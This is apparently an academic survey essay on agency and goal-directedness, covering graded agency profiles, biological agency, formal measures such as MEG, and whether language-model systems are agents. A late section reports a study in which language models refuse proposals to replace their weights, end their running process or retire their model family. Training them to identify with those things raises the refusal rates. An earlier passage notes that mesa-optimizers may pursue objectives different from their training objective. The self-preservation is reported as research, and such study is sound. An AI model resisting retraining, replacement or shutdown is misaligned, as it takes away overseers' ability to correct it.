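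According to Dung, "A has more agency than B" is literally true only if A scores at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. The corporation therefore has more agency than the bacterium. Neither the bacterium nor the chess program has more than the other, because the program scores higher on goal-directedness and planning and the bacterium scores higher on efficacy. As with the earlier scores for the six test cases, these are the comparisons that hold for every choice of positive weights, since a large enough weight on any dimension where B scores higher would put B ahead.

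### From a profile to a verdict

A profile doesn't by itself determine whether something is an agent. A cluster account sets a threshold that the profile must meet, while a prototype account measures how close the profile is to a typical agent's, so the two accounts can classify the same thing differently.

Suppose an agent is anything that scores above zero on at least four dimensions. Then the chess program and the corporation are agents, but the thermostat and the bacterium, which score above zero on only three, are not.

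If the typical agent is an adult human who scores 2 on all five dimensions, we can add up how much each of the other cases differs from the human. The corporation differs by 1 point, the chess program by 5, and the thermostat and the bacterium by 6 each. If an agent can differ by at most 3 points, only the corporation qualifies.

A zoologist might choose a simple animal as the typical agent, such as a jellyfish with the same scores as the bacterium. The bacterium and the thermostat are then at distance 0 from the typical agent, the chess program at 3 and the corporation at 5, so everything except the corporation is an agent. A higher score never counts against a system under a cluster rule like this one, but it can under a prototype rule, because a system can differ from the typical case by having too much of something. The two approaches classify systems the same way when a prototype is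 a weighted list of features to have or lack, as in the bird example.

None of the graded accounts described so far is a prototype account, because none specifies a typical agent and measures similarity to it. Chan and colleagues list features that increase agency, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer profiles, but neither sets a threshold. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, needed a criterion for inclusion and turned Chan and colleagues' list into a loose cluster concept. The criterion is a combination of the four properties "to some significant degree", but the index doesn't specify how many properties or what degree.

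Dung still gives a classical definition with a single condition. A system is an agent if and only if it is minimally goal-directed, because scoring above zero on any of the other four dimensions arguably presupposes minimal goal-directedness. The profile then describes what kind of agent it is. If the thermostat's single response is too simple to count as pursuing a goal, its scores for autonomy and efficacy also drop to zero, and it isn't an agent.

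None of these accounts is a family-resemblance theory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look for what unifies seven influential definitions of AI agents, and conclude that autonomy is a key property of all of them. The wording of the definitions only partly supports this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, and doesn't mention autonomy. Four of the seven explicitly mention sensing or perceiving the environment, and a different set mentions goals or tasks. All seven involve acting or behaving in some way, but many things that nobody calls agents also act or behave in some way. Overlapping similarities link the definitions themselves, even though each tries to state what agents have in common.

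### Is the word too diluted to use?

Brinnae Bent (2025) thinks this variety is harmful. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* describes two papers from the same AI conference. One uses "agents" for a group of language models that make medical decisions together, and the other uses it for programs that learn to play hide and seek. Benchmarks for "agents" therefore test different things, and their results are hard to compare. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

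Bent proposes three minimum requirements for agency. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and keep a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Systems that meet all three are then rated on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal complexity, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is a modest agent. It scores highest on coherence and autonomy, because it keeps a map and returns to its charger, and lowest on learning.

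This proposal combines a classical definition with a profile. The thermostat fails the definition because it doesn't plan, and so would the bacterium, although the proposal is meant only for AI. The chess program plans, but it is unclear whether moves on a virtual board have a lasting effect on an environment.

Standard requirements would make it easier to compare benchmarks, and Bent avoids one objection by calling the graded property "agenticness" and leaving the philosophical concept of agency alone. But the requirements still leave a gray area, because they use terms like "meaningfully" that need interpreting, and Bent accepts that one system could count as an agent while another of similar design doesn't. The examples also don't quite match the requirements. The paper excludes older expert systems partly because they can't learn, yet learning isn't one of the three requirements, and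 the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent although it can't improve with experience.

### Is agency a relation?

Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* raises a more radical objection to all of these accounts. It argues that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, depending on whom they hold accountable, rather than a property of an individual system. The paper names Chan and colleagues as a target and calls the claim that agency is "increasing" nonsensical. In support, it cites the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured".

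Timaite and Castelle adopt a framework from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, in which agency has two sides. One is flexibility, which covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. The other is accountability. Others praise or blame an accountable agent for what it does, and the agent has rights and duties to act and to give reasons. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions from 1990s AI research against this framework. All six included control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any part of accountability, namely obligation.

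This view reverses some of the earlier classifications. The corporation becomes one of the clearest agents, because courts and customers hold it responsible for what it does. Nobody holds a bacterium or a thermostat responsible for anything. Whether the chess program is an agent could depend on who is dealing with it.

Timaite and Castelle also have a political worry that companies could shift blame for failures onto their products if the public comes to see AI systems as agents. Chan and colleagues had already tried to prevent this by separating agency from responsibility. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so calling a system an agent need not excuse the people who deployed it. Chan and colleagues use the word to challenge the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They also argue that if we decide in advance that a machine can't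 have agency, we won't notice when we are handing over our own.

The relational view is right that accountability is more than a capacity inside a system, and most technical definitions leave it out. But this doesn't show that "more agency" makes no sense, because debt is also a relation between people, and a person can owe more or less. Flexibility, which is half of the framework, also seems to come in degrees, since one system can anticipate other people's reactions better than another. Timaite and Castelle have a stronger case against a single total that combines such capacities, but Dung also rejects such a total.

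The two sides are partly answering different questions. We have to examine a chess program to learn whether it will find a winning move, but we have to look at the people around it to learn whether anyone must apologize when it cheats.

### Is biological agency an empty concept?

Whether a bacterium should be called an agent is also disputed, even though biologists have studied what it does in great detail. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that calling it one adds nothing. They argue against the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

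One of DiFrisco and Gawne's examples is wound healing. Saying that an organism pursues the goal of healing doesn't predict when healing will fail, and nobody can remove the organism's "agency" to see what changes. Biologists explain healing by tracing the signals between cells, and they use natural selection to explain why those signals work well. Another example is *E. coli*, which can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose. One could call this a choice, but DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe it as a system with two stable states, because some chemical reactions also switch between stable patterns without being agents.

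They are equally critical of the idea that agency comes in degrees. Birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, but it doesn't help to say that those dinosaurs could fly a little. Similarly, the fact that human agency evolved gradually doesn't show that bacteria have a small amount of it. This is a good argument against inferring degrees of agency from evolution alone. It is less effective against a profile with several dimensions, which can record that an ancestor had feathers or strong forelimbs and still score it zero for flight.

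In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that some enthusiasts have claimed too much, but he accuses the critics of a category error. He thinks agency is something to be explained, not an explanation that competes with mechanisms. Melting is real even though it consists of molecules breaking their bonds, and nobody calls photosynthesis an empty concept because chemists can describe each reaction. Natural selection gave foxes the tendency to chase hares, but we can't tell from that when a particular fox will give up, which depends on how hungry it is and what else it has to do.

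This answers the charge that agency can't be real if it has mechanisms, but it doesn't yet show that the concept is useful. Physicists can measure the temperature at which ice melts, while Ball says a theory of how organisms set and rank their goals is still to be developed. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, makes explanatory indispensability one of two tests that a scientific account of agency has to pass, and critics think such an account fails this one. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend the more modest claim that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and need less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. A concept could be useful in these ways without being indispensable.

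The critique also weakens Barandiaran and colleagues' account less than its title suggests. DiFrisco and Gawne object that internal causes can't be what makes something an agent, because the composition of a moon's interior affects how much the tides heat it. But a moon fails the account's other two conditions, since it doesn't maintain its own boundary or have requirements for survival to meet.

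Their objection to goals is more serious for Dung. Animals tend towards death from many starting points, and most living things stay close to the ground, yet neither is their goal. Dung makes minimal goal-directedness the only condition for being an agent and says we can detect it from overt behaviour, which requires a way to distinguish the states a system seeks from those it merely ends up in.

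## Is goal-directedness one property, and can it be measured?

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after almost any push, and an animal eventually dies whatever happens to it, but neither outcome is a goal. Ending up in the same state is therefore not enough for goal-directedness. Accounts of what else is needed fall into three families. On behavioural accounts, a system is goal-directed to the extent that it keeps reaching an outcome when circumstances change. On structural accounts, it must contain a representation of the goal and search for ways to reach it. On interpretive accounts, it is goal-directed if we predict it best by treating it as if it had a goal.

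### Reaching the same outcome in different ways

The biologist Daniel McShea describes goal-directed behaviour in terms of plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points, and persistence if it returns to its course after a disturbance. A bacterium has both, since it reaches sugar from many places in a dish and heads back if a current sweeps it aside. Both features come in degrees, and we can measure them without knowing how the system works.

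But the marble has both features too. It also fits Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system, a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Gravity and the shape of the bowl alone bring the marble to the bottom.

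A behavioural theorist can reply by testing more kinds of disturbance. If someone builds a ridge across the bowl, the marble stops behind it, whereas a hungry mouse will go round a wall to reach food. This puts the marble near the bottom of the scale, though still on it. But someone then has to choose which disturbances count, since a thermostat copes with an open window but not with a broken boiler.

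### Searching for the best option

A structural account excludes the marble altogether. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

The chess program is a clear example of an optimizer. A thermostat doesn't compare options, and as far as anyone knows, neither does a bacterium. The algorithms that train neural networks are also optimizers, because they search through possible settings of a network's parameters. The trained network may or may not be an optimizer. If it is, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its developers used in training.

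The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers this definition a promising start, but he doubts that we know what "explicitly represented" means. People have goals, but it isn't clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objects that the definition doesn't distinguish human planners from gradient descent, the usual AI training method, which just keeps making small changes that improve the score.

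In 2020 Ngo proposed six traits of goal-directed cognition instead:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future;
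- coherence: all its parts work towards the plan it judges best;
- flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Each trait is a spectrum, so the list can be used to profile a system's agency. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A satnav is slightly consequentialist, because it routes drivers around traffic jams. Humans score high on most traits but are often internally conflicted, which makes them less coherent.

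Kenton and colleagues comment that Ngo has a much stronger kind of agency in mind than they do, and that each trait leaves room for interpretation. Ngo's own objection also partly applies to the list. To find out whether a neural network considers many plans, we have to know what a plan looks like inside it, which is about as hard as recognizing an explicitly represented goal. But a graded list lets us say that a system plans a little, whereas the definition of an optimizer requires a yes or no.

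### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided questions about internal structure by focusing on how we predict what a system will do. One strategy, the physical stance, is to use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's construction. Another, the intentional stance, is to treat the system as having beliefs and desires, and work out what it would rationally do. On his view, a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting it.

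*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three systems. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third system is AlphaGo's policy network, which picks good moves in the board game Go without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but it is easy to say that it wants to win.

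This makes goal-directedness depend partly on who is doing the predicting. Someone who knew all of the network's numbers and could calculate fast enough could predict its moves without mentioning winning. Ngo has a different worry, that the stance works only when we already know what goals a system is likely to have. We know roughly what goals people and Go programs have, but not what goals a new kind of neural network might have. And if we allow any goal, almost any behaviour achieves one. For example, we could say that the marble's goal is to spend as much time as possible at the bottom of the bowl.

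### Agent or device?

To make Dennett's idea precise, Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, some rule leads directly from its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, it chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. They start by treating the hypotheses as equally likely, and then use Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

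They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covers rules that depend only on what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. The agent hypothesis covers four goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the hypothesis with the lower number fits better.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
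|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the path to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. The inefficient path to the blue balloon also favours the agent hypothesis, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The random path is classified as a device with a probability of 0.92, although neither hypothesis explains it well, so a "device" classification doesn't mean that anyone has found the mechanism.

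On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With agents that stick to a single goal, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis at 64.5 (lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis's score for the same movements fell to 30.3, much better than the device hypothesis. Similarly, a triangle that always headed for an empty corner would fit none of the four goals, however determined it looked.

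### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues see two problems with this approach. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple that attributing a goal to it can't simplify the description. And a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just as it would if it wanted to stop the water.

"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In its example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25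 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

Now suppose we put the cheese on the right with probability only 0.1, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now gives it the 0.7 chance of getting the cheese. Whether the mouse switches to left shows whether it was choosing right because of the cheese. We could also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, which should again make it switch. The rock fails this kind of test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

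A thermostat fails too, because it would still switch the device on in cold rooms if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by trial and error. The training process adapts to changes in the environment, but the trained system usually doesn't, because nobody updates it after training.

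It is less clear whether a system that can read about changes meets the definition. A language-model agent that is told its controls now work in reverse might respond correctly without further training. We could count this as adapting its behaviour, or as applying the same fixed behaviour to a new input. The result depends on that choice, and Kenton and colleagues say that the answer for borderline cases depends on where we draw the boundary of the system.

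### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score based on the intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

For this we need to know what a system with the goal would do, and we shouldn't assume that it always succeeds. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore use the most random behaviour that achieves that level. If U(d, s) is the expected value of action d in situation s, the predicted probability of d for a single decision is:

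P_β(d | s) = e^(β·U(d, s)) ÷ Σ e^(β·U(d′, s))

The sum runs over all n available actions d′. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β rises, the best actions become more likely, and when β is negative, the system favours the worst ones. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of [average of ln P_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

The average runs over the situations that the system meets and the actions that it takes in them.

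Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which makes e^β = 2 and e^(−β) = ½, so the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess would give ln ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

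The same mouse gets a different score if we ask about a different goal. Suppose the goal is to be on the left, wherever the cheese is. The mouse goes left half the time, so this goal doesn't help to predict its behaviour at all. Here are the scores for several mice:

| | Goal: get the cheese | Goal: be on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
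| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score for pursuing it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give it a negative score instead.

If we don't know a system's goal, we can calculate the score for every goal on a list and take the highest. Adding goals to the list can't lower the score. If the list includes goals about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum, because we can credit it with the goal of doing that. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in scoring a language model on goals about the text it outputs. We need to use goals about some effect of the text instead.

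In one experiment, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a target area while avoiding a cliff. Enlarging the target lowered the agent's goal-directedness score for that target, even though the agent still behaved optimally. More ways of moving succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at the target. The score stayed high when the measure searched over many possible goals, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and a goal restricted to those squares predicted its path better than the whole target did.

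MEG handles the example of death well, because a system always scores 0 for an outcome its actions can't affect, and an animal will die eventually whatever it does. The marble is harder to exclude, because it gets the full 0.69 for heading to the bottom if we treat rolling left or right as a decision. The score measures how well a goal predicts a system's decisions, but we first have to decide what counts as a decision.

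### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's results with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − result of acting at random)

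Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model is able to average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

The researchers used a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Another was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third also required the model to build the towers, while the environment sometimes changed the model's actions or inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all these difficulties. To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested it separately on the parts of each task, such as finding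 the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had separately.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but still seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built poorly matched towers without doing so.

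The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking was also similar, with exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers counted how often a model measured a single block or watched how it responded when a tower kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't bring it close to its full ability.

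The length of the conversation can't fully explain why models do worse on whole tasks. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to do the whole task themselves. It is harder to rule out the alternative explanation that combining several steps is a separate ability, which some models lack. Everitt and colleagues reply that the logs nearly always show models with the right idea of how to proceed, but a model that knows it should measure first may still be unable to keep track of many noisy readings while planning a tower.

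The score measures how fully a model pursues the goal that someone gives it, so a low score also doesn't mean that the model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and that it may be pursuing brevity at the expense of accuracy. A thermostat would probably score close to 1, because it has no unused abilities. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would score.

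### Looking for the goal inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) both tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal states. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public parameters. The model received a text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

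On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were the best available in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence of plasticity, since the model seemed to follow the goal rather than a habit like moving right.

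Other grids contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. On these grids, the one goal in the model's instructions is not, by itself, the best predictor of its behaviour.

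The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They located the goal only roughly, but their top prediction was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids. The model had just read a map with the goal marked on it, which makes this result less impressive. A system that avoided the goal square would also need to represent the square's location.

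On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That may be true, but some wrong moves would look right on any inaccurate map, so we need to know how often this would happen by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%).

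Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the starting position was different. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the positions of the map text or just before the model's answer. The model therefore contains information about the goal's location, but we don't yet know whether the patterns the probes found guide its moves.

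### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score like MEG measures only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

If all the actions have the same expected value, MEG's predicted probabilities are equal for every β, and the score is 0 whatever the mouse does. This applies to two of the examples that Rajcic and Søgaard meant to show that MEG gives strange results. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, so every strategy for getting cheese is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese and draws in the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards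 the missing cheese, but this is true only in the sense that none of it is goal-directed towards cheese.

Their question about how finely to describe a goal is much better. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or only to have it? Offering the mouse bread can separate some of these goals. But for any goal that survives such tests, we can think of a more specific one that would have led to the same behaviour so far. The same problem arose with the larger targets in MacDermott and colleagues' experiment, where a narrower goal predicted the agent's path better than the one it was given credit for reaching.

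This is a good reason to doubt that a system always has one exact goal, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has any goal. If a mouse goes to food from every starting point and takes a new route when we block the old one, we know it isn't wandering at random, even if we can't say whether it is seeking cheese or calories.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that calculations become unmanageable when several agents react to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. But a quantity can be too hard to compute in practice and still be objective.

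They are equally sceptical about detecting goals by looking inside a system. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, so there may be no common sign of it. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then used probes to try to identify the task from each network's parameters. The probes did no better than chance. However, these networks only sorted data points and had no outcome to bring about. The probes also used only the raw parameters, whereas Arghal and colleagues recorded a model's activity while it was moving towards a goal. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers can find goals in a system that acts.

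Rajcic and Søgaard's broader conclusion is partly right. A MEG score depends on which goals, decisions and situations we consider, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Once we have specified these, the score is a matter of fact, just as the cue validity of flying for "bird" is once we have said which animals are in the park. But we can't have a single number for how goal-directed a system is in general. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend instead observing systems in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence. This might well show how systems behave when they interact, but an observer who calls a system persistent still has to specify which outcome it persists in pursuing.

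### When the measures disagree

Suppose a chess program reads the rules from a file before each game, searches through possible moves and plays the one with the highest score. Engineers then train a neural network to copy its moves. The network responds to each position in one step, and a thorough inspection has found no search inside it. In ordinary chess, it plays exactly as the program does.

Now suppose someone changes the rules so that a player wins by being checkmated, and gives both systems the new rules file. The program starts choosing moves that lead to its own checkmate. The network can't use the file, so it keeps playing as before until someone retrains it.

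| | Searching program | Copying network |
|---|---|---|
| Wins from varied positions and after setbacks | yes | yes |
| Searches for moves that score high on a represented objective | yes | no |
| The goal of winning predicts its moves in ordinary chess | yes | yes |
| Changes its moves when the rules change | yes | no |

Orseau and colleagues' method and MEG would give both systems the same result in ordinary chess, because they use only the moves. The definition of an optimizer and Kenton and colleagues' test would both distinguish the two systems. Everitt and colleagues' score could rank them differently again, because a language model that understood the new rules but played carelessly would pass the test of adapting and still score badly on how well it used its abilities.

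The measures disagree because they measure different properties. A system can reach an outcome reliably, search for ways to reach it, or adapt when its actions have new effects, and it can do some of these without the others. Every entry in the table is correct, and learning more about the two systems wouldn't change any of them.

Some disagreements have a different explanation. Orseau and colleagues' method and MEG both try to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. If they gave different answers about the same mouse, we should suspect that the difference came from the lists of goals or the models of random and mechanical behaviour that they use. It would then make sense to ask which measure was better.

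The separate properties may still tend to occur together because some help produce others. A mouse that compares routes and notices changes will reach its food in more circumstances than one that follows a fixed rule, so searching and adapting could help explain why many animals are persistent. If the same pattern held across learned systems, "goal-directed" might name a natural kind even though no single test defines it. To test this, researchers would have to apply several of these measures to many systems and check whether the rankings are similar. Everitt and colleagues found a consistent order, but this is only limited evidence because they mostly used the same measure on different tasks.

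Until then, which property matters depends on what we want to predict. Assuming that the copying network wants to win is enough to predict its next move in ordinary chess, but that assumption would mislead us once the rules changed.

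## Do language models and the systems built on them count as agents?

People who ask whether a language model is an agent may mean the trained parameters, the character the model presents in a conversation, or the whole system of model, tools, memory and instructions. These candidates have different features of agency, so two people who seem to disagree about whether "the AI" is an agent may be talking about different things. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a chess program, because the whole program works towards one result.

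### Which part is the candidate?

The parameters, or weights, are a long list of numbers. They normally stay the same between conversations, and they do nothing until a computer uses them to process text. Suppose a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate a sale, and each instructs it to get them the best price. The two instances of the model have opposite goals but identical weights, so neither goal belongs to the weights. But if both instances are polite without being told to be, their politeness probably comes from the weights.

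A single model can also play many characters. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan suggests in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that we can view the model as a simulator and the characters as what it simulates. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters have minds of their own, which emerge as the user and the model each try to predict the other. At minimum, it claims that it may be useful to treat a character as if it had beliefs and desires that last through a conversation. That is plausible, but it is also useful to treat the characters in a novel that way, and those characters don't act on anything outside the novel.

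The whole system is the most natural candidate for the agent in actions such as editing a file, because the weights can't do that without tools. The system can also keep its goal when the model changes. If a company replaces the model but keeps the instructions, notes and tools, the system may continue the task where it stopped.

### Can we ask the model?

A model's own account of what it is doesn't settle which candidate is the agent, because a little training can change that account. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. They trained one version of each model to describe itself as its weights, another as the process now running, and the others as their family of models, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 dialogues, which another AI model had screened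 to exclude wishes and value judgments.

The researchers then asked the models to approve proposals such as replacing their weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. The table shows how often the models refused, averaged across all five.

| Proposal | No extra training | Trained to identify with what would end | Trained to identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
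| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Retire the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

In every row, models refused more often when they had learned to identify with the thing at stake than when they identified with something else. Hao and Ho claim that every version protected what it identified with more than the original model did, but the averages support this only in the first three rows. The first column is less reliable because one of the five models declined to answer most of these questions before the extra training. The effect is less selective than the paper suggests. Models that identified with their running process refused a new goal 85% of the time, more often than those that identified with the goal itself.

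The training also changed what the models said about copies. Before it, they accepted an identical system running elsewhere as "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, the models that identified with their goal did so in 80% of answers and those that identified with their weights in 70%, but those that identified with their running process never did. A sixth version learned that it was its weights together with its tools, access and memory. It accepted the copy as itself in 90% of answers, but was no more protective of its weights than the original models were.

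The models chose between options in imagined situations, with no tools and no real actions, and the researchers trained each version only once. The results suggest that developers could change which parts of itself a system tries to preserve just by telling it what it is, but Hao and Ho haven't shown that a system with tools would act on such answers.

### The case for agency

The strongest philosophical case for agency is about the whole system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on almost all of the theories they consider, language-model agents have beliefs and desires. On an account like Davidson's, this would be enough for agency if those beliefs and desires also cause what the system does.

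Their main example is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a file to which the program adds observations. A language model, GPT-3.5, picks out the important entries, draws general conclusions from them and plans the resident's day. It can revise the plan when something unexpected happens. One resident, whose backstory included a wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

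According to one group of theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident's behaviour fits these theories. It also fits interpretive theories such as Dennett's, because it would be hard to explain all the resident's conversations without attributing a desire for a party. Neither kind of theory requires any particular internal structure.

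Schwitzgebel's theory is less favourable to language models, because his stereotype of a believer includes conscious experiences. If language-model agents aren't conscious, they can at best be in-between cases of believers. If desiring that something be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, a system without consciousness would have no desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say a language model can't form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself, so it has a weaker claim to agency than a system built on it. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the file and the program that uses it.

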